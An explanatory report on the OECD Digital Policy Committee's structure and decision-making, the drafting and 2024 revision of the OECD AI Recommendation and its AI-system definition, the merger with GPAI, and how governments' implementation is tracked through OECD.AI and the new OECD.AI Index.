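# The OECD Digital Policy Committee and Its Work on Artificial Intelligence

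## What is the Committee, who sits on it and how does it decide?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris through which 38 mostly rich countries compare their policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards. Its Council, made up of ambassadors from those countries and the European Commission, makes the final decisions. Committees of national officials work out policy in each field, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, drafts the papers and runs the projects.

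The Digital Policy Committee (the Committee) covers telecoms networks, data and privacy, digital security, online safety and AI. It handles most of the OECD's AI policy. It proposed the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding set of principles that the Council adopted in 2019 and that the G20 used as the basis for its own.

The Committee itself is much older. The Council created it on 1 April 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. It became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2014, according to the OECD's *In-depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), and took its present name in 2024, according to the terms of reference that the OECD issued that July for its outside AI experts. The terms of reference cite no Council decision for the last change, but the meeting papers fit the date. Camacho Castillo (2024),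 in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Ramiro Camacho Castillo respecto a su participación*, reproduced the agenda of the April 2024 session, where papers from 2023 still bear the old initials, CDEP, and those from February 2024 onwards the new ones, DPC. (Camacho Castillo, a Mexican telecoms commissioner, was attending for the first time as a vice-chair. His report to colleagues at home is an unusually full account of how a session runs.)

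### Who decides and who advises

Governments nominate the Committee's delegates. The full Committee meets twice a year, and its working parties meet around the same dates. A bureau, made up of the chair and vice-chairs, steers the Committee's work, and an expanded bureau oversees the drafting of the two-year work programme. For the 2025–26 programme, members ranked their priorities in January 2024 and discussed a draft in April. They then had to endorse a final version in writing before it could go to the OECD's Budget Committee for approval.

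The Committee has five working parties under it, which are smaller official bodies of government delegates. They cover AI governance, connectivity, data governance and privacy, digital security, and economics and measurement. AI was the most recent of these subjects to get its own working party, which the Committee created in March 2022 out of an informal expert group on national AI policies. According to the OECD, most of its members are the officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries. They direct the Committee's AI programme, including the data work behind OECD.AI, the organisation's public website on AI policy.

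The expert network covers a similar subject, but it only advises and does not produce official OECD guidance. It first met in early 2020 and consists of groups of unpaid specialists from government, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. Each OECD country may nominate two members per group. A group typically meets online for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and aims for full consensus, though it can settle for "rough consensus", meaning agreement by at least half the participants plus one. The Secretariat has a good deal of influence over who advises, since it selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries and can invite extra experts to fill gaps if the co-chairs approve.

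Four outside bodies also have a standing role alongside the Committee: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee. The last two joined in 2008. According to the OECD's April 2024 Council paper on digital policy, this made the OECD one of the first international organisations to engage formally with such groups on digital questions. All four take part in the AI working party and nominate people to the expert network. They also lobby for their positions. Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology* page, for instance, has position papers on government access to private data and on the questionnaire in which AI companies report how they apply a G7 code of conduct.

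Member governments make the Committee's decisions by agreement rather than majority vote, partly in closed sessions. On 3 April 2024, the day before the open session, delegates of OECD members and the EU met alone to discuss candidate countries, the list of observers, AI partnerships and co-operation with China. Some members wanted closer digital ties with China, including on AI, and others did not, so the delegates kept the matter under review.

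### From draft to publication

The Secretariat usually drafts the Committee's reports, delegates send comments, and numbered revisions circulate until the text is ready. A report on semiconductors followed this route. In April 2024 the Secretariat briefed the Committee on its joint chip work with the Committee on Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship: an informal exchange network, a classification scheme for production data and a series of country reviews. Delegates had nothing to approve at that stage. On 20 November 2025 the Committee "approved and declassified" the finished report (OECD, 2025, opening page), and the industry committee did the same by written procedure, meaning by correspondence instead of at a meeting. The Secretariat then prepared the report for publication.

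Committee papers are initially restricted to delegations, so when delegates consent to declassify a report, they both endorse it and release it. Their consent does not commit any government to follow the report's advice, and it need not involve much discussion at the meeting. By Camacho Castillo's account, delegates cleared more than a dozen reports and chapters at the two-day April 2024 session, alongside a long list of other business. Most of the close reading must have happened earlier, in the working parties and in written comments.

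A Recommendation goes through more steps, because the Committee cannot adopt one itself. The 2024 revision of the AI Recommendation began with the Council's instruction to the Committee to report on the text within five years of its adoption. The AI working party discussed it between November 2022 and March 2024, including in dedicated sessions. The draft report was in its fourth revision by the time it reached the Committee, and the Secretariat had adjusted the agenda item again after a working party discussion nine days before the session. Delegates agreed to send the changes to the Council "for adoption", and the Council adopted the revision that year. The same governments sit on both bodies, so a text the Committee has agreed to should contain little that surprises the ambassadors, but the Recommendation is formally an act of the Council, not a decision of the Committee.

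### The chairs

The OECD lists Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's science ministry, as chair of the Committee in 2018–19 and, at the same time, of the temporary expert group that did the preparatory work for the Recommendation. Yoichi Iida of Japan was chair by 2022. In a 2022 collection of interviews with OECD committee chairs, he recalled working in the early 1990s in the Secretariat division that served the Committee. He later chaired a G7 working group in 2016 and a G20 task force in 2019, both on digital policy, and relied on OECD staff for analysis in each. The OECD and the G7 exchange ideas on AI partly through people like him.

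Iida still introduced himself as chair at a June 2025 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation specialist in the Slovak government, chaired the AI working party in 2024, according to a conference biography, the OECD's *Juraj Čorba*. Either chair may have been replaced since then.

### AI work elsewhere in the OECD

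Many OECD publications on AI have little to do with the Committee. The largest separate effort is probably the programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which began in 2020 with German support and draws on three directorates, including those for education and for employment. The public governance staff study AI in government, which the OECD's Digital Government Outlook 2026 covers. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* summarises that report. Financial markets, health and tax have their own committees, each with a digital agenda.

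The Council paper of April 2024 treated this spread as a co-ordination problem and set up a task force of directors under the Secretary-General to deal with it. The front matter of an OECD report on AI normally names the committee that approved it.

### The merger with GPAI

Since 2024, a second set of government meetings on AI has taken place within the OECD. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in June 2020 as a separate partnership hosted by the OECD, with fifteen founding members, including India, Singapore and the EU. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work under the GPAI name. The 44 member countries of the combined partnership were all the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. According to the OECD's timeline, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total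 to 46 countries. The EU also takes part.

GPAI has its own governing bodies, described in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A council of ministers and senior stakeholder representatives gives general direction. The plenary, which meets twice a year, approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and decides on new members. A smaller steering group prepares the plenary's work. Business, unions and civil society attend the plenary as observers but don't take part in its decisions. All member countries have equal standing, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and the OECD Secretariat provides staff support.

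The GPAI plenary, not the Committee, directs GPAI's programme. The Committee's AI working party directs the Committee's own AI programme, but the two programmes overlap heavily. Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, with Singapore and Korea in the chair. Their priorities, as summarised by GPAI (2026), included expanding the policy database on OECD.AI, which began as an OECD project, and wider use of the company questionnaire, which came out of the G7's code of conduct and whose answers appear on the OECD's website. Čorba at one point both chaired the AI working party and co-chaired GPAI. The experts have also merged into one community of more than 500. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*, on 8 December 2026, is open to that community and to GPAI delegates, and Sara Rendtorff-Smith, the head of the Secretariat's AI division, will moderate it.

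### Does a rich countries' club have the standing?

An obvious objection to the OECD's role is that it writes standards for a technology used worldwide, while most of the world's people live in countries with no vote there. The OECD acknowledged in a 2024 Council paper that much of the world's output, population and trade lies outside its membership.

Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry made a version of this complaint to Iida's panel in June 2025. Singh argued that a few companies in a few countries hold the real power of AI, and that the Global South needs a part in making decisions. This was a partner's criticism of AI governance in general rather than an attack on the OECD, and Singh cited the merged GPAI's commitment to inclusion with approval.

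The Committee can include countries outside the OECD in its work. The OECD's *Participation Plan*, whose newest entry dates from May 2023, lists seven countries as participants in the Committee and all its working parties: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Russia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. (The Council suspended Russia in March 2022.) Another 24 are invitees, which the Committee may ask to particular meetings or agenda items. No country holds the closer status of associate, which requires a fee and adherence to a long list of OECD standards, including the AI Recommendation. Countries applying to join the OECD can follow all discussions except confidential ones, but candidacy gives them no part in decisions. By mid-2026 there were eight candidates, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand.

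The gaps are large. The Council invited China to become a participant in 2006, and India and Indonesia in 2013, but none of the three had accepted by the date of that plan. The delay alone proves little, since the Council invited Brazil on the same day as China and Brazil did not reply until 2018. But the split over China in April 2024 suggests that some members were by then no longer keen on a closer relationship with it.

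GPAI partly answers the objection. India and Brazil are equal members, but China does not belong, and Senegal is the only member from sub-Saharan Africa. New members must pay annual dues of EUR 20 000 and adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, which only the OECD Council can amend. Members outside the OECD, such as Senegal, therefore have a full say over GPAI's projects but no seat on the body that controls the Recommendation underlying them.

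Governments that dislike those terms now have another organisation to turn to. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Ethiopia, which has been on the Committee's list of invitees since 2023, is a founding member. The new organisation is untested, but the OECD can no longer assume that non-member countries will take part in its work for lack of an alternative.

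### The official evaluation

The OECD periodically evaluates its committees. Its evaluation of this one covers 2009 to 2020, which includes the writing of the AI Recommendation but ends before the creation of the AI working party and the GPAI merger.

| Criterion | Rating | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | High | 9 points |
| Effectiveness | Medium to high | 9 points |
| Quality of products | High to very high | 9 points |
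| Functioning | Highly satisfactory | 5 points |

Effectiveness received the lowest of the three nine-point grades, and it bears most on whether the Committee matters. The Committee's direct policy impact was rated "moderate", based on data from the OECD's internal reporting. Interviews were more favourable, with policymakers crediting the Committee with spotting trends early and treating digitalisation as more than a technical subject. The evaluators also singled out the open drafting process of the AI Recommendation as good practice for other committees. Such interviews tend to favour the body under review, so the "moderate" rating deserves at least as much weight.

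The evaluators were most concerned that fewer delegates were travelling from national capitals to the Committee and several of its working parties than in the three years before the review period. Officials from capitals usually draft the laws and run the programmes at home, so a report that only a country's diplomats in Paris have discussed still has to reach those officials before it can change policy. In the first of their five recommendations, the evaluators told the Committee to find out why fewer were coming.

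## How was the AI Recommendation written, and what does it say now?

According to *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024), the OECD's work on AI policy began in 2016, when G7 technology ministers met in Japan and the OECD ran a foresight forum on AI. The OECD then held a conference in Paris on 26–27 October 2017, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". It concluded from this early work that governments needed a stable international policy environment to build trust in AI and to get more people to use it. The Recommendation still has both aims, and its preamble describes trustworthiness as something firms should compete on.

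### From expert group to ministers

In May 2018 the Committee agreed to form a temporary expert group to work out what a set of principles should cover, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The OECD lists 55 members of the group. Of these, 31 came from the delegations of 23 countries, two from the European Commission, and nine from the business, union, civil society and technical bodies that have a standing role alongside the Committee. The other 13 were invited experts, mostly from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part from outside the OECD, but China, India and the countries of Africa and South America sent no delegates.

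USCIB, an American business association, later wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. As a lobby group, USCIB has reason to tell its members this, but the business delegates did include employees of IBM and Microsoft.

According to the background note to the OECD's original *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. Subgroups worked on a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for its lifecycle, and the OECD later published the results in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*.

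The experts completed their recommendations in Dubai, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a session description from the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Government delegates then had about a month to consider them before the Committee approved a draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March. Pam Dixon, who runs the non-profit World Privacy Forum and was a member of the expert group, put the approval at about four o'clock on the Friday afternoon in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019). The OECD's drafting history mentions consultation with other OECD bodies but does not list what the delegates changed. They probably kept most of the structure, because the interval was short and many officials had sat in the expert group, where they could have objected.

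The 2019 Recommendation covered most of the subjects trade unions had raised early on, but not as obligations. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account of the first expert meeting, the unions' advisory committee, TUAC, asked for a right to explanation, humans "in command" of AI, money for workers whose jobs change, collective bargaining and obligatory testing. The Recommendation included labour rights, a "capacity for human determination", support for displaced workers, dialogue between unions and employers, and information that lets people challenge a result. It did not mention collective bargaining by name or make testing obligatory.

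Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up to it alongside the 36 countries that were then OECD members, according to the OECD (2019) announcement.

### The ten principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in its current version, has five principles on values and five on government policy. It defines "AI actors" as the people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, including those that only deploy or operate it. "Stakeholders" include AI actors and anyone the system affects.

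| Principle | Who should act | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders | Seek benefits for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and protection of nature |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors | Respect these values throughout a system's life; address disinformation that AI amplifies; provide human oversight and safeguards against misuse |
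| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Explain what systems can and cannot do; make people aware that they are dealing with AI; help those affected to understand an output and those harmed to challenge it |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Nobody named | Keep systems safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions; be able to override, repair or retire them; strengthen information integrity |
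| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for how systems work; keep data and decisions traceable; manage risks at every phase |
| 2.1 AI research and development | Governments | Consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in open datasets and open-source tools |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Governments | Widen access to data, computing power, networks and shared knowledge |
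| 2.3 An interoperable governance and policy environment | Governments | Consider controlled trials of AI; review existing rules; co-operate so that different jurisdictions' rules are compatible |
| 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market | Governments | Teach people to use AI; support workers whom it displaces; promote its responsible use at work |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Governments | Share knowledge; promote global technical standards; develop comparable indicators |

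The safety row has a gap because principle 1.4 states that AI systems "should be" safe and that mechanisms "should be in place", without specifying who should build them. Elsewhere the Council calls on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles", and principle 1.5 makes them accountable for doing so. These provisions cover everyone in general, but if one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a hospital runs the product, the Recommendation doesn't establish which of the three must be able to switch it off.

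### What adherents commit to

An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment, and the governments that join expect one another to do their best to carry it out. An OECD Decision, by contrast, binds every member that did not abstain. Governments that join the AI Recommendation undertake to promote and implement its five values principles and to follow its five policy principles at home and in international co-operation. They can do this through laws, guidelines, funding or a national strategy. The text contains no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure, and companies are not parties to it.

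Supporters have always pointed to the influence such texts can have. Think Digital Partners' *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards* (2019) argued that non-binding OECD Recommendations had often become the basis of international standards and national laws, and gave the OECD's privacy guidelines as the example. Dixon also compared the AI Recommendation to the privacy guidelines but left open whether it would have as much influence. Its definition of an AI system is the part that has been most widely adopted in law.

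### The definition of an AI system

The Council replaced the 2019 definition on 8 November 2023. Both versions begin with "a machine-based system", and the differences come after that.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
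| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

An OECD post explains the changes in wording. The drafters removed "human-defined" because a system can pick up an objective from rules or training, as well as from developers who program it directly. To "infer" means to run an input through a model and compute an output, as when an image recogniser turns pixels into a label. The word "content" makes it clear that the definition includes generative AI. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are real too. Adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its owner.

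The developers of ChatGPT, one of the OECD's own examples, chose how to train it but did not write out the objectives behind each answer. The model acquired those partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback. A lawyer working from the 2019 definition could argue that such objectives were not "human-defined", and would also have to classify a poem it wrote as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The 2023 wording resolves both problems because it includes implicit objectives and adds content, such as a poem, to the list of outputs. The user's prompt is the input. ChatGPT fits the definition whether or not it goes on learning after release, since adaptiveness may vary from system to system.

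The old definition probably already covered ChatGPT, since the OECD describes content as technically a subset of the outputs it listed. On that point, the revision settled an argument but did little to widen the scope. It is harder to say what the new definition excludes, because its inputs can include rules as well as data. The Committee addressed such technical matters in a separate explanatory memorandum, published that March (OECD, 2024).

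Two binding instruments have since used the wording. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, copied the 2023 definition almost word for word into its AI convention, changing "can influence" to "may influence". The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the same central passage, from "explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". But the EU's drafters moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, where a system "may exhibit" adaptiveness. They also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 version. The OECD had dropped that phrase because it could be read as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

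OECD (2024), a report to the Council that reviewed the Recommendation after five years, stated that both bodies had adopted the OECD's definition. The matching wording confirms this, so the claim does not rest only on the OECD's account of its own influence. The timing also fits, since Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* described the new definition as headed for the Act while the EU was still negotiating.

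Governments also influenced the OECD's definition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act listed "content" among the outputs two years before the OECD did. The OECD post gives alignment with lawmaking in the EU and Japan as a reason for updating the definition urgently, ahead of the full five-year review. The Committee and its AI working party approved the new wording in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it just over three weeks later. The OECD gave governments a common wording when they needed one, and some of that wording had come from the governments themselves.

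### The revision of 3 May 2024

The report to the Council found the rest of the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes to most of the principles. Ministers adopted the revision on 3 May 2024.

The most important change for AI safety is a new clause in principle 1.4. If a system risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", it should be possible to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. The OECD added the clause in response to discussion of humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom had hosted six months earlier. That was quick for a standard that governments agree by consensus. However, the clause applies "as appropriate", and the Recommendation does not define "undue harm".

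The drafters also moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because they apply to every principle. This makes sense as editing, but only those passages gave "AI actors" a task under safety, so the current safety principle does not specify who should carry it out.

The Recommendation covers information integrity, meaning people's ability to get accurate and varied information, in two places. AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and there should be mechanisms to protect information integrity "where technically feasible". Both clauses include a reminder to respect freedom of expression. The OECD was responding to increasingly realistic synthetic content and its possible effects on democratic debate. The text doesn't specify the mechanisms, so a government could cite labels on AI-generated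 images, media literacy classes or neither. Under a related addition, there should be safeguards against deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses the developer never intended.

The transparency principle became broader and, in one respect, weaker. AI actors should now disclose what a system can and cannot do and, "where feasible and useful", give plain information about the sources of its data as well as its logic. The 2019 text did not include that condition. It also tied the right to challenge a result to plain information about the factors and logic behind it, whereas the current clause refers only to "information" that makes a challenge possible. The OECD presented these changes as clarifications, but they could leave a person refused a loan by an opaque model with less information for challenging the decision.

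Responsible business conduct is the OECD's term for companies looking for and dealing with the harm they may cause, including through their suppliers. The accountability principle now asks AI actors to adopt it and, as appropriate, to co-operate with suppliers, users and others. The risks it lists include violations of labour rights and of intellectual property, a concern that the OECD said had grown dramatically with generative AI. The wording also changed from "bias" to "harmful bias", since not all bias leads to unfairness. Separate OECD guidance, which the Committee oversees with the Investment Committee, helps multinational companies apply the AI principles together with the OECD's older guidelines on business conduct.

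The environmental change is small. The 2019 text already mentioned protecting nature and sustainable development, and the revision added "environmental sustainability" to the end of the same sentence. In its report, the OECD explained the addition by citing the energy, water and emissions involved in training and running AI, and argued that the principle should be read as favouring energy-efficient designs. The principle itself includes none of this detail, and developers are not asked to measure or publish their energy use.

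As national AI policies multiplied, the OECD wanted "interoperable" rules, which differ from country to country but remain compatible. Under Principle 2.3, governments should now co-operate across borders and regulate by outcome, setting a goal but leaving some freedom in how to reach it. This suits the Recommendation because its adherents regulate AI in different ways. The EU has a single law for all sectors, while the United Kingdom chose in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators.

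The smaller additions included open-source tools, social protection for displaced workers and better public services. In its press release, the OECD (2024) presented all the changes as a response to general-purpose and generative AI, though neither term appears in the principles. As of September 2026, the official text lists no later amendment, and its principles match those in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

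### Are the principles too vague?

In December 2023, the OECD sent a questionnaire to the governments that had signed the Recommendation. The main difficulty they reported was turning its high-level principles into practical measures, and they asked for technical standards, certification and guidance for particular sectors. One respondent said that more work might be needed to find out how well the principles deal with risks from frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The OECD did not name the governments behind these answers. Seventeen replied to a question about AI's opportunities but only seven to one about its risks, so a single comment on frontier AI is weak evidence of how many shared the worry.

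The wording supports the critics. The ten principles do not specify which dangerous abilities a company should test for before releasing a powerful model, what result should stop the release, or whom to tell if something goes wrong. The same principles apply to a spam filter and to the most advanced model. They call for risk management that matches an actor's role and the context, which allows stricter treatment of the more dangerous system but does not require it. Before the text existed, TUAC had asked for mandatory testing, but under principle 2.3 governments "should consider" experiments in controlled environments.

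The OECD defends the broad wording by saying it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Broad wording also makes agreement easier. The Committee works by consensus, and a compulsory test or a fixed threshold would have given each delegation something specific to reject. This can't be tested against the 2019 negotiations, but it is plausible, since 42 governments, including the United States, Brazil and the Baltic states, had signed a year after the experts' group was approved.

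The text supports the claim about durability fairly well. All ten principles survived the 2024 review, and the opening clause on accountability, one of the vaguest, is unchanged. The comparatively precise phrase "human-defined objectives" aged worst, lasting four and a half years. Broad wording was therefore the right choice for a shared vocabulary.

The Recommendation works less well as an instruction, as the override clause shows. A developer could satisfy the clause with a tested shutdown procedure or with a sentence in a policy document, and the text gives governments no basis for preferring one to the other. The Council left such detail to the Committee and told it to keep producing practical guidance. Governments can revise guidance faster than a Recommendation, but adherents have not committed to following that guidance. The Committee must report on the Recommendation again by May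 2029 and at least once every ten years after that.

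## Have governments done what the Recommendation asks?

Nearly all the governments that have signed the Recommendation have a national AI strategy or are writing one, and together they have reported hundreds of AI programmes to the OECD. There is much less evidence that the Recommendation caused any of this, or that the programmes work.

### Who has adhered

By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU joined in 2024 and Saudi Arabia in June 2025, bringing the total to at least 48. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) gives the number of non-OECD adherents as ten, which matches if the EU is included. By that count, India, Senegal and Serbia had joined GPAI without adhering to the Recommendation, which GPAI now requires of new members.

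The EU takes part in the OECD's work without being a member, so it needed its own procedure. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a note to the ambassadors of the EU's member states, lists the steps. The Committee approved the revised Recommendation on 4 April 2024. On 19 April the European Commission told the member states it intended to declare the EU's adherence when OECD ministers adopted the text on 2–3 May. National officials examined the text on 23 April and had no reservations. The ambassadors then had to send it to ministers as an "A item", the EU's term for business that ministers approve without debate. The OECD Secretariat also had to accept a declaration that the Commission would issue on the EU's behalf.

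Of the EU's 27 members, all but Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus had already adhered to the Recommendation individually, so the EU's own adherence added few new countries. But it did commit the institutions that write and apply the EU AI Act.

### How the OECD follows up

Most of the information in the Committee's reports to the Council comes from governments. Twice a year, the Secretariat invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to fill in a survey on their AI policies, including their budgets and target groups. The answers go into the policy database on OECD.AI. The Secretariat compiles the material, the AI working party develops the report, and the Committee sends it to the Council.

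A government that has done little faces no penalty beyond possible embarrassment among its peers. Even that is mild, because the OECD's reports mostly name countries as examples of good practice. The officials who run national AI policy also sit on the working party that assesses it. Governments have many other OECD texts to attend to besides the Recommendation. The Council adopted 15 new or updated legal instruments between May 2024 and June 2025, according to an annual OECD update.

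The OECD's 2021 stocktake covered only the five policy principles. It drew on meetings of the OECD's expert network between February 2020 and April 2021 and on a policy database that the OECD ran with the European Commission. The 2023 edition covered all ten principles, using initiatives that governments had reported by May of that year. It also compared ways of regulating AI, from ethics frameworks to dedicated laws. Both editions offered policymakers examples to learn from, but these examples don't establish how many adherents have carried out a given principle.

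The 2024 report to the Council drew on the database and the questionnaire of December 2023. As of January 2024, the OECD counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, of which the adherents and the EU had reported 850. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

These figures average about 18 initiatives per adherent (counting the EU) and about seven per non-adherent. The gap is weak evidence that the Recommendation had an effect, since most adherents are rich countries with larger research budgets and more officials to fill in surveys.

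The OECD found "progress" on one principle after another, but its report also described several gaps:

- Few adherents had ways to monitor and evaluate their own AI strategies.
- Measures to protect human rights and fairness consisted mainly of non-binding guidelines.
- Governments were doing little to track AI's effect on jobs or to help workers through the change, and training often missed low-skilled workers.
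- Some adherents lacked the technical knowledge or money to put the principles into practice.

The missing evaluations matter most, because without them a government can report that a programme exists but not whether it helped anyone.

### What the policy database can and cannot show

OECD.AI is useful for finding out what other governments are trying. A civil servant drafting rules for hiring software can look up policies by country, type of instrument or target group. The database also covers countries that have not adhered to the Recommendation, which in 2022 included China and India.

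Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University did the most thorough outside check of the site's contents. For *Building Trust in AI* (2023), she and a research assistant went through the entries that 62 governments (61 countries and the EU) had on the site on 25 August 2022. Aaronson found evaluations for only four of 814 programmes, or 0.49%. Responding to an early version of the paper, the OECD said that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. That was a fair answer in 2022 but less convincing by 2024, when the OECD itself reported that monitoring and evaluation of national strategies were still rare.

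Aaronson also found problems with the entries themselves. Argentina's national AI plan appeared twice, as did a German programme of research centres and an Australian scholarship scheme. Portugal had listed a programme to simplify administrative procedures, which had no visible connection to AI. According to *Most countries are failing to report on and evaluate their AI Initiatives*, a summary by the Elliott School of International Affairs, some entries did not match what governments reported on their own websites. In some cases she found no evidence of government action.

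The choice of categories also affects the results. Aaronson found only 41 initiatives, about 5%, with words such as "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles. The OECD counted 170 under its theme of values-based principles. Her method misses relevant policies with plain titles, such as Canada's rules on automated decisions by federal agencies, so 41 is too low. But the OECD's figure relies on what governments reported under that theme, and neither number measures how well the policies protect people.

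The count of 1,020 initiatives is therefore best read as a measure of how much governments report. A large research fund and a short guidance note can each count as one entry, and a government whose contact point reports diligently will look more active than one whose contact point does not.

### Tools for putting the principles into practice

The OECD also offers practical help, partly because adherents complained that the principles were too general. Its catalogue of tools and metrics lets organisations share ways to make AI trustworthy, including software, procedures and training material. By early 2024 the catalogue held more than 700 tools, 34 of them specifically for generative AI. Users can search it by objective, such as fairness or transparency.

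The February 2022 classification framework helps officials describe an AI system and the setting in which people use it, so they can judge its risks. A translation program and a program that detects disease may use similar techniques, but an error in detecting disease can do far more harm. The US standards agency NIST used the framework in its voluntary guidance on AI risk.

The newest tool is the AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD built under GPAI and scheduled for release at a ministerial side event on 2 June 2026 (OECD, *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials can search it in ordinary language for policy examples and guidance to adapt to their own country. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the OECD developed it through interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, where participants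 raised problems such as poor infrastructure. That is a better starting point than assuming every ministry is staffed like one in a rich country. The toolkit is optional, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved a policy.

### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published a technical paper on the OECD.AI Index, its attempt to measure implementation more systematically (OECD, 2026). The index has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's policy principles: research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, governance, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Each component is divided into sub-components, which together contain 28 indicators (OECD, 2026).

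To build such an index, statisticians make the national data comparable, estimate missing values, convert the indicators to a common scale, and then weight and combine them. The simple example below scores each country by its position between the lowest and highest performers and uses equal weights throughout. Its figures are invented, so the result is not a real OECD score.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
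| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale public AI research funding of €30 per person, when the lowest country spends €10 and the highest €60 | (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) | 0.40 |
| Average it with a second research indicator, on which the country scores 0.70 | (0.40 + 0.70) ÷ 2 | 0.55 |
| Average the research component with the other four | (0.55 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.70) ÷ 5 | 0.62 |

If the biggest spender raises its funding from €60 to €110 per person, the country in the example drops from 0.40 to 0.20 on that indicator and from 0.62 to 0.60 overall, although it has changed nothing. Missing data can also lower its score. If the country had no figure for the second research indicator and statisticians estimated 0.30 when the true value was 0.70, its original total would be 0.58 rather than 0.62.

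The OECD does not intend the index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it advises care when comparing years because the data and indicators may change. It presents the results as country profiles showing relative strengths and weaknesses. Governments may still use the results as a ranking. In 2025, before the index came out, Saudi Gazette reported that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world on the OECD's AI observatory, but it did not explain what the ranking measured.

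The index measures a mixture of policy and capacity. The OECD describes it both as a gauge of "national AI capabilities" and as a way to track implementation. But a rich country with strong universities may have a great deal of AI research whether or not its government has considered the Recommendation, and a poorer country could follow the advice carefully and still have few researchers. The index also has no separate components for the five values principles, so it can't be used to tell whether AI systems in a country are safe or whether people harmed by them can challenge the outcome.

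On an earlier project page, *AI Index*, the OECD said the index would cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of the principles. The index appeared 21 months after that review ended and covers only OECD members, which leaves out Brazil, Egypt and the other non-member adherents. The OECD plans to add them as comparable data become available.

The OECD also presented the methodology and results to the AI working party five times during development. This probably made governments more willing to accept the index, but it also let them object to unflattering measures. Researchers outside government can be blunter. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, ranks 80 countries on their policies and practices in its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025).

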